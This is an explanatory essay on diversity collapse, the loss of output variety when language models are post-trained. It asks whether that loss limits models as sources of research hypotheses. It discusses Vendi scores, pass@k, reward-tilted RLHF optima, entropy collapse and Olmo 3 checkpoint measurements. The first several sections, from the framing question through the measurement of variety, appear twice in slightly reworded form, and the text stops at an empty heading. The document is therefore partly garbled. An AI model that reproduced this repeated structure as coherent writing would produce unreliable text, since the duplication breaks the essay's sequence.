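# Whether diversity-collapsed language models can generate useful research hypotheses

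## The question and the concepts it needs

Diversity collapse is the drop in variety among a language model's outputs for a given request after the training that turns it from a predictor of text into an assistant. This training also makes the model more reliable, and for most uses that gain outweighs the loss of variety. That may not be true for proposing research hypotheses, because a hundred versions of the same proposal are little more useful than one. The question is whether the loss of variety limits language models as sources of hypotheses, in science generally and in AI alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) in particular.

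A materials scientist who wants a solid battery electrolyte that conducts lithium ions better might ask a model for 100 hypotheses. These may all be worded differently but contain only a handful of ideas, most of them small changes to LLZO, a ceramic that already dominates the literature. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They did not measure this case, but they ran a similar experiment. They gave 12 models from four companies the text of a published paper and asked for one new hypothesis extending it, ten separate times per model and paper. On 50 papers about AI for materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ones. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the count only to 3.6.

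Looking at outputs, as in a result like that, can show only that variety is low. Showing that training lowered it requires comparing the model with itself before that training, and showing that research suffers as a result requires some measure of what the research produced.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Given the start of a document, a base model writes one of many plausible continuations. Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate chosen example answers.

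Preference training often follows. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to those comparisons, then train the language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preference judgments with a program that tests each answer, for instance against a known numerical result, and training reinforces the correct ones.

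A language model generates text by sampling, however it was trained. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's original probabilities. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more equal.

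A researcher can get 100 hypotheses from a model either by drawing 100 independent answers to the same request or by asking for a long list in one session. In a single session, the model has access to its earlier ideas and can avoid repeating them, at least until they drop out of its memory. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, used a version of GPT-4 that held about 80 ideas at a time. Repeats could set in after that, and the remedy was to give the model summaries of its earlier ideas. Bisht and colleagues drew independent samples, so their figures describe what a model proposes without access to its earlier ideas.

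### Measuring variety

Because a model can phrase one idea in many ways, researchers measure variety in meaning rather than in wording. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding distance is 1 minus that similarity, and the simplest measure of variety is the average distance over all pairs of texts.

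The average distance between ideas does not show how many distinct ideas a collection contains. To measure that, *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows from ecology, where biologists express a population's diversity as an effective number of species. This number is exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the population is spread across species with shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Four equally common species give exactly 4. A collection of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares gives 1.38, because the squares are so rare that the collection is not much more varied than one with only diamonds.

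Texts overlap in meaning, so they do not sort into species. The Vendi score handles this by building the table of similarities between all n texts, dividing it by n, and taking the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result, which add up to 1 and can play the part of the shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if no two have anything in common. For example, suppose every pair among ten hypotheses has a similarity of 0.72, the average Bisht and colleagues found within a single model on the materials papers. The largest eigenvalue, 0.748, reflects what the ten hypotheses share. The other nine eigenvalues are 0.028 each, and the score is about 3.1, close to the 2.9 that Bisht and colleagues measured.

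A score of 2.9 out of ten is less low than it looks. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5, because scientific sentences always have something in common, so 6.5 is a more realistic ceiling than 10. Hypotheses extending the same paper also have to share its subject, and the prompt must have made them more similar by requiring each one to address a gap or open question that the paper identifies. The comparison sets include no hypotheses by human scientists, so we can't tell from this experiment whether ten people under the same instructions would have scored much higher. I would therefore use the score to compare sets produced in the same way, but put little weight on it as a literal count of ideas.

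## The question and the concepts it needs

Diversity collapse is the drop in variety among a language model's outputs after the training that turns it from a predictor of text into an assistant. This training makes the model more reliable, but it also makes its answers to any one request more alike. The gain in reliability outweighs the lost variety for most uses, but it may not for proposing research hypotheses, because a hundred versions of the same hypothesis are little more useful than one. The question is whether the loss of variety limits language models as sources of hypotheses, in science generally and in AI alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) in particular.

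A materials scientist who wants a solid battery electrolyte that conducts lithium ions better might ask a model for 100 hypotheses and get 100 different sentences but only a handful of ideas, most of them small changes to LLZO, a ceramic that already dominates the literature. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) raise this pull toward familiar electrolytes as a concern in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They did not measure it, but they ran a related test. They gave 12 models from four companies the text of a published paper and asked for one new hypothesis extending it, ten separate times per model and paper. On 50 papers about AI for materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6.

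A result like that shows only that the model's outputs have low variety. To show that training reduced the variety, one has to compare the model with itself before that training. Showing that research suffers as a result also requires some measure of what the research produced.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Given the start of a document, it writes one of many plausible continuations. Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate chosen example answers.

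Preference training often follows. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to those comparisons, then train the language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of preferences to check each answer, for instance against a known numerical result, and reinforces the correct ones.

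A language model writes by sampling, however it was trained. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the draw: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower values favor the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

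A researcher can get 100 hypotheses from a model by making the same request 100 times independently or by asking for a long list in one session. In a single session, the model can see its earlier ideas and avoid them while they remain in its memory. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, used a version of GPT-4 that could hold about 80 ideas at a time. Beyond that, the model could start repeating ideas, and the remedy was to give it summaries of its earlier ones. Bisht and colleagues drew independent samples, so their figures describe what a model proposes when it can't see its earlier ideas.

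### Measuring variety

A model can phrase one idea in many ways, so researchers measure variety in meaning rather than wording. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Embedding distance is 1 minus that similarity, and its average over all pairs of texts is the simplest measure of variety in meaning.

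*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows a measure from ecology, the effective number of species, to estimate how many distinct ideas a collection contains, which an average distance does not show. The calculation starts from entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly a population is spread across species, where pᵢ is the share belonging to species i. The effective number is exp(H). Four equally common species give exactly 4. A collection of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares gives only 1.38, because the squares are rare.

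Texts overlap in meaning, so they do not sort into species. The Vendi score handles this by building the table of similarities between all n texts, dividing it by n, and taking the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result, which add up to 1 and can play the part of the shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n, the number of texts, if no two have anything in common. Suppose every pair among ten hypotheses has a similarity of 0.72, the average Bisht and colleagues found within a single model on the materials papers. The largest eigenvalue, 0.748, reflects what the ten share. The other nine eigenvalues are 0.028 each, and the score is about 3.1, close to the 2.9 they measured.

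A score of 2.9 out of ten is not as low as it looks. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5, since scientific sentences always have something in common, so 6.5 is a more realistic ceiling than 10. Hypotheses extending the same paper also have to share its subject, and the prompt required each one to address a gap or open question that the paper identifies, which probably made the answers more similar. The comparison sets include no hypotheses by human scientists, so the experiment cannot show whether ten people under the same instructions would have scored much higher. The score is useful for comparing sets produced in the same way, but it is a poor literal count of ideas.

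*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which generates and tests hypotheses automatically, takes a blunter approach and tries to count the distinct ones. It groups hypotheses by embedding, then repeatedly asks a language model whether two of them are equivalent. If more than 70% of the replies are yes, it merges the two.

None of these measures captures quality. A set of random sentences would get a high Vendi score, which is why Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a separate measure of quality. The results also depend on which outputs are compared. Within-prompt variety is how much answers to the same request differ, while across-prompt variety is how much the kind of answer changes from one request to another. A model could give a researcher ten different ideas about each paper but offer the same ten kinds of idea every time, such as a larger dataset or a combination of two known methods.

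Post-training can greatly reduce the diversity of a model's answers to the same prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that 16 answers from a base model counted as about 3.4 distinct ones, while 16 from its post-trained descendants counted as about 1.8.

### One attempt and many

When answers are right or wrong, there is another way to ask what a model can produce. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, where n is at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

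pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averaging over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 20 samples, pass@1 is 1 − 18/20 = 0.10. For pass@10, 43,758 of the 184,756 possible groups of ten contain no correct answer, which gives 1 − 0.24, or about 0.76. The tempting shortcut is to plug the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰, which gives 0.65. Chen and colleagues warn that this formula is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

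Variety matters because repeated attempts help only if they differ. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A model can therefore improve on pass@1 while getting worse on pass@100, and researchers disagree about whether RLVR has this effect on base models.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer. On 164 programming problems, the strongest model in the same study solved 37.7% with one sample and produced at least one working program within 100 samples for 77.5%. When it submitted only the sample to which it had assigned the highest average probability, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%. About five sixths of the gain from extra samples therefore depended on running the tests, and few research hypotheses come with such tests.

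### Proposing, choosing and testing

Richard Feynman described the search for a new physical law as guessing it, computing the consequences and comparing them with experiment. When a model produces hundreds of guesses, somebody also has to decide which ones are worth testing, so hypothesis generation then has three steps: proposing, choosing and testing.

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, require a scientific idea to be both novel and valuable, since a novel idea can be arbitrary and a valuable one redundant. Variety is a separate property that belongs to a set of ideas, whereas novelty belongs to a single idea and depends on what the field already knows. A model could propose the same novel and valuable hypothesis a hundred times, and the set would have no variety. People usually want variety because nobody knows in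 advance which proposal will turn out to be the valuable one.

The choosing and testing steps differ in how much they can establish. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a software test suite, determines whether an answer is correct, while a judge model, a language model that rates ideas, only gives an opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research steps on their own, concludes that discoveries are trustworthy where a verifier decides what counts as one. Many of these systems are research agents, which are language models equipped with tools that can propose an idea, run the experiment and continue from the result.

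### Where the worry came from

The worry about variety started with people who used base models heavily and disliked their replacements. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher who writes as janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with the post-trained text-davinci-002. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time it was asked "are bugs real?" When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

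Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. This can happen because a higher temperature makes unlikely continuations more probable whether they are good or bad. Suppose one continuation has 99% of the probability and ten thousand others, mostly nonsense, share the remaining 1% equally. At temperature 2, the first continuation's probability falls to about 9%, and nearly all of the remaining 91% goes to nonsense.

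The post's title originally included "due to RLHF". Janus then learned that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and added a correction. The observations still held, but RLHF could not explain them. A reply on the same forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, later disputed that RLHF plays a special role, and a commenter answered that reinforcement learning has a long history of collapsing in this way.

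In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) turned the complaint into a plan for alignment research. They argued that fine-tuning and RLHF significantly narrow what a user can get out of a model. A company selling a chatbot has good reason to accept this because it cares about the worst outputs, but high variance helps a researcher who is looking for an idea and cares about the best outputs, even if they are rare. Kees and Janus proposed leaving base models as they are and having a human steer them through an interface that generates a tree of many continuations for the user to prune. Their evidence came mostly from their own experience with the models.

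Later that year, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) published the first careful measurement in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post varied much less than the SFT version's, in both wording and embedding distance. The gap was small across different posts. The two versions hardly differed on a third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to the SFT model reduced variety further, although one would expect it to restore variety.

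People often cite this result for more than it shows. It compared RLHF with SFT and did not include a base model. Early tests on general instruction-following showed no meaningful difference in variety.

### The argument in its present form

Bisht and colleagues give the fullest version of the worry as it applies to science. It comes down to three premises:

1. Post-training narrows what a model proposes.
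2. Good research depends on unusual proposals.
3. Nothing in choosing or testing makes up for the loss.

If all three hold, post-trained models are worse at finding useful hypotheses than they could be, and adding more software around them will not fix this. Bisht and colleagues limit the claim to the natural sciences. They do not dispute that machines can make discoveries on their own in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a bad idea within seconds.

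Bisht and colleagues illustrate the need for unusual proposals with Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. He won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. The example fits less well than it seems to, because Shechtman began with a strange observation rather than a strange hypothesis, and refusing to discard an observation is a testing skill. They also grant that AI does well on problems that humans have stated clearly and that mostly call for optimization, and a good deal of useful research is of that kind.

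On choosing, they argue that critics and rankers only reorder samples the model has already drawn, and cannot add weight to regions that post-training has "thinned". That is correct, but how much it matters depends on how thin those regions are. An idea that turns up on average once in 100 samples has a 63% chance of appearing in the next 100, while one that turns up once in 10,000 has a 1% chance. More sampling and a good selector can recover either kind of idea, but the second needs about 100 times as many samples.

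Testing could make up for the loss in a different way, since a surprising result changes what a researcher asks next. Bisht and colleagues doubt that current agents respond to results this way. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues (2026), who analyzed more than 25,000 agent runs and found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of cases.

The remaining claim is that post-training causes the narrowing. Bisht and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues for the effect of both RLHF and DPO, but that study did not test DPO. Their own experiment included no base models, and they call its result only "consistent with" the effect of preference training. Their paper also contains a rival explanation. Journals favor positive results and ideas that fit prevailing theory, so a model trained on the published literature would lean toward consensus even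 before post-training. Twelve models trained on much the same papers might converge for that reason alone. Separating the two causes requires testing the same model before and after each stage of its training.

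## How post-training narrows a model's outputs

Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR can all narrow a model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model roughly the variety of its example answers. Preference training and RLVR shift the model's existing probabilities toward answers that earn more reward, so the variety that remains depends on the rewards and on its initial probabilities.

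### Imitating a few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes the loss −Σ q(y) log p(y), where q(y) is the share of examples that give answer y and p(y) is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is smallest when p = q, so a model that learned perfectly would give answers exactly as varied as its examples.

Suppose a base model spreads its probability evenly over ten approaches to a problem, and the SFT examples use only three of them, in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the model learns to reproduce those shares exactly, the effective number of approaches falls from 10 to about 2.5. The other seven disappear even if they are good, because no example used them.

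The loss function in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not favor narrow answers. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls SFT "mass-covering" because the loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to any example in the data. Varied examples should therefore produce a varied model, but developers often get their examples from another model, called a teacher, and a post-trained teacher can pass on its own narrowness.

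### The reward-tilted distribution

In RLHF, training looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, usually the one SFT produced. The KL divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and is zero only if they are the same. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

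The best possible π has a simple formula. With R(y) as the reward for answer y, the objective is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total over all answers, Z, gives one:

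π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". DPO is based on the same formula.

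Because the reward sits in an exponent, modest differences can have large effects. Take four hypotheses that the starting model proposes equally often, to which a reward model gives scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7:

| β | Score 1.0 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.7 | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.9% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 21.4% | 3.98 |
| 0.1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 2.58 |
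| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 | 1.00 |

The scores are the same in every row. At β = 0.01 the model would propose the top hypothesis almost every time, although the reward model rated the next one only slightly lower and could easily be wrong about which is better.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself explains much of the variety lost in reinforcement learning. On their account, the optimal distribution under common settings has a single peak, so even an algorithm that solved the problem perfectly would lose variety. When the KL penalty weight β is 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that were equally likely before training about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

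A small β can favor a better answer over a more familiar one. In one of their examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out 6.7 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. The optimum favors the familiar answer when β is above about 0.13 and the better one when it is below. If a reward model could recognize good unusual hypotheses, weak regularization would help make them more likely, though the trained model might end up proposing little else.

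Actual training stops well short of these extremes. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model, the average embedding distance between its answers fell only from 0.220 to 0.193, and the number of distinct answers hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured story writing by branching factor, roughly the effective number of plausible next tokens. The branching factor was 2.35 after SFT, and further training lowered it to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. These differences compound over a long text, but many of the lost continuations would only have reworded the same story.

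Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty (a larger β) reduced variety further, which the formula also fails to predict. The formula describes the model that ideal training would produce, and real training can produce a different one.

### When every correct answer earns the same reward

RLVR usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their odds relative to one another stay the same whatever the value of β. Suppose a base model gives a familiar correct answer 30% of the time, an unusual correct answer 2% of the time, and wrong answers the other 68%. With a small β, the wrong answers almost disappear and the two correct answers rise to about 94% and 6%, still at odds of 15 to 1.

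GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because the target has one dominant peak. But the base model already had that peak, and the unusual correct answer is now three times as likely as before. If RLVR reached this optimum, it would remove only wrong answers.

In practice, the narrowing can go further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, across several values of β, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the starting model already favored. If training had preserved the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, this would not have happened unless that model had almost never chosen 2.

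*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. The ideal target may be a distribution that the model cannot represent exactly, so training can only approximate it. Each approximation is scored by its rate of correct answers minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. When β is small, a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety. For example, a varied model might be correct 98% of the time with a divergence of 1, and a repetitive model 99.9% of the time with a divergence of 10. At β = 0.01, the varied model scores higher, 0.97 to 0.899. At β = 0.001, the repetitive model scores higher, 0.989 to 0.979.

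Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them and notes that the tilt formula does not cover such cases. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) warned in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution, and they saw the penalty as protection against this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, not only to weak regularization or too little exploration.

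Variety can shrink without a penalty, even among equally good answers. In the simplest form of this training, each answer has a score, called a logit, that determines its probability. Each step changes the logit in proportion to the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the model gives a familiar correct answer 60% of the time, an unusual correct one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. The familiar answer's logit then rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the unusual answer's in proportion to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Both earn the same reward, but the familiar answer's logit rises three times as much because the model already produces that answer more often.

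### Entropy collapse during reinforcement learning

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency at the level of single tokens. Reinforcing an already likely token lowers the model's entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. The first effect outweighed the second for most of training, so entropy kept falling.

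They trained 11 open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance, according to a 2025 summary of the paper. A simple law fits the relation between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices for the next token, the law means that performance rises linearly as that number falls. Performance peaks at b − a, when H = 0 and the model has only one choice at each step. If entropy starts at 0.3, or 1.35 effective choices, a 73% fall leaves 1.08 choices. Under the law, the model has then made about three quarters of its possible gain in performance, which is consistent with the reported result.

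Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance. The fit alone does not show that better performance requires losing entropy, and in their experiments, models trained with methods that kept entropy higher scored better on math tests.

Token entropy is also an imperfect measure of variety in ideas, because a single token can determine which of two very different hypotheses a model generates, and the rest of each can be almost deterministic. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on other prompts. This is some reason to expect reinforcement learning on math to narrow a model's math more than its research proposals, but the study did not test proposals.

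### Following one model through its training

These mechanisms show how each stage could narrow a model, but not how much it does in practice. Karouzos and colleagues measured this with Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release the training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including math, programming, summarization, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured variety mainly by embedding distance.

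The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that all go back to the same base model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Their SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same kinds of training, but their SFT examples came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
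- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for math, code, instruction-following or a general mix.

The table gives the change in variety at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
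| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of the Think line's loss of variety happened at SFT, ranging from 45% on a precise instruction-following test to 80% on one of the summarization tasks. That left little for DPO to remove. In the Instruct line, more variety survived SFT and DPO removed more of it, including 63 points on a task of predicting what a program does. Reinforcement learning had mostly mild effects, but it reduced the Instruct model's variety by 37 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

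The SFT in the Instruct row started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on the broader examples raised this to 62%, then DPO cut it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%. So SFT removed variety with one dataset and restored some with another. This fits the view that the number and range of teachers matter, but the two datasets also differed in format and subject matter, and Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the number of teachers by itself.

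Post-training reduced variety in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, a measure of variety in words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance, which tracks differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone reading a batch of these answers could easily overestimate their variety.

Sampling settings cannot explain these gaps. The study ran all models at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model's outputs were somewhat more varied at its recommended settings, so the study slightly understates the loss of diversity.

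### How much reinforcement learning did on its own

The 93% for RL-Zero is a weaker defense of reinforcement learning than it seems, because these models had also learned less. On GSM8K they solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%, while Think solved about 93%. Training that hardly changes what a model can do probably would not change its variety much either.

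Two of the six runs are a better test because they did improve the model. A code run with longer training raised first-attempt success on the programming test HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and overall variety on that test rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. The instruction-following run raised accuracy on its own kind of task from 45% to 60%, and variety on that task also rose. In the code run, however, the correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones, with an average distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve a model without reducing its overall variety, but still make its correct answers more alike.

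A plausible reason for the mild effect is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas SFT pulls it toward someone else's. Lambert describes research by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model family's technical report, is consistent with this: during reinforcement learning of the 7B reasoning model, divergence from the starting point grew only gradually.

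### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

Training can improve a model while reducing variety, for example by removing eight different wrong answers that the base model gives to a math problem. To separate this improvement from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

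On GSM8K, variety among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the decline therefore remains when wrong answers are excluded. The rest reflects the removal of wrong answers, which Karouzos and colleagues call quality control.

They report that genuine narrowing makes up 83% of the loss on following precise instructions, 57–64% in math, 38% on a set of basic programming problems called MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The order of the tasks is more reliable than the percentages. The paper's detailed results imply about 65% for the final Think model on MBPP, above the stated 38%. The HumanEval figure is based on very few problems, because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems, even with 16 attempts at each.

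Embeddings can also miss differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead, the average difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model. By that measure, the final model had fewer ways of solving the same problem, which limits what repeated sampling can recover.

Research hypotheses have no answer key, so nobody can make this split for them directly. A base model's proposals might be varied partly because many are confused or impossible, and losing those would do no harm. The results on checkable tasks suggest that some good alternatives would disappear too, but the share varied too widely between tasks for us to estimate how many.

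### Turning off the chain of thought

Writing out a chain of thought might itself steer a model toward one conclusion. If so, a user could get variety back by asking for an immediate answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so the Think models answered directly.

The paper concludes that removing the model's reasoning restored no variety, and its measurements support this on most tasks. On GSM8K, variety was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, while accuracy fell by 18 percentage points without reasoning. On questions about contested values, removing reasoning raised variety from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 in the base model. The narrowing on these tasks must therefore come from what the model learned, not from the format of its answers.

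Summarization is an exception that the paper's conclusion omits. Without reasoning, variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323 in summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 in summaries of news articles. The summaries also got much worse. A judge model preferred the Think model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% without it. Some of the recovered variety probably came from this drop in quality.

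### Where the blame falls

In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the loss of variety, although Bisht and colleagues point to preference training as the likely cause of narrow scientific proposals. SFT on answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, and both lines of assistants passed through that stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removed another 4 percentage points in one line and 23 in the other, and reinforcement learning changed little on average in either.

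Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the narrowing. One of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with RLVR, which could have narrowed its outputs before SFT passed that narrowness on to Olmo. The study did not measure the variety of the teachers' outputs, so it cannot show where the narrowness began. The order may also differ in other models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compared training stages in the earlier OLMo 2 models and found that the stages' effects depended on the recipe and the size of the model. The strongest current models have far more than 7 billion parameters, and their developers do not release a checkpoint after every stage.

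None of the 15 tasks asked for research ideas. Story writing is probably the closest, since it has no single correct answer and people want variety. On that task, 16 answers from the base model counted as 6.9 distinct ones, while 16 from either final assistant counted as 2.6. However, a judge model preferred the assistants' stories about 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

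Embedding distance may also miss differences that matter in science. "This additive raises conductivity" and "this additive lowers conductivity" are opposite hypotheses with similar embeddings. On the story task, a separate measure of whether answers contradict one another fell much less, from 1.16 to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct. Values above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreement. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the chain of thought before measuring, so a Think model whose chain of thought covered five hypotheses but whose final answer was always the same one would count as having only one idea.

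## What one attempt and many attempts reveal

Embedding distance shows that a post-trained model's answers are more alike, but not whether the model has lost any good ones. Pass@k tests this more directly. If a model given hundreds of attempts at each problem solves fewer problems after post-training than before, the narrowing has removed correct solutions as well as variety.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test and reported that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get enough attempts. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not add new ones. Other researchers have since disputed both the measurement and the conclusion.

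### When the base model overtakes

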